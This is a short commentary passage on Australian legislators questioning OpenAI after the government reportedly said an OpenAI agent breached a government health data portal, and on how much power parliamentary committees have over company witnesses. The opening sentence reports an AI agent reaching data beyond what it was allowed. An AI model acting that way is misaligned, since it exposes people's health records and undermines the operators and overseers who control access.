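Australian legislators have put questions directly to OpenAI because, according to VOA, their government said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Investigators can check an answer about which records an agent reached against the portal's logs, but few people outside an AI company can check a general warning about AI.

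Australian parliamentary committees also have more power over witnesses than the Security Council has over its guests. They can usually summon witnesses, demand documents and take evidence on oath, and parliament can treat a misleading answer as contempt. But the maximum fine for a company is A$25,000, and a committee can't in practice compel an executive who stays in California. The legislators' main advantage is that they can call OpenAI's local staff back when an answer is incomplete, and the company has a reason to send them as long as it wants Australian customers.
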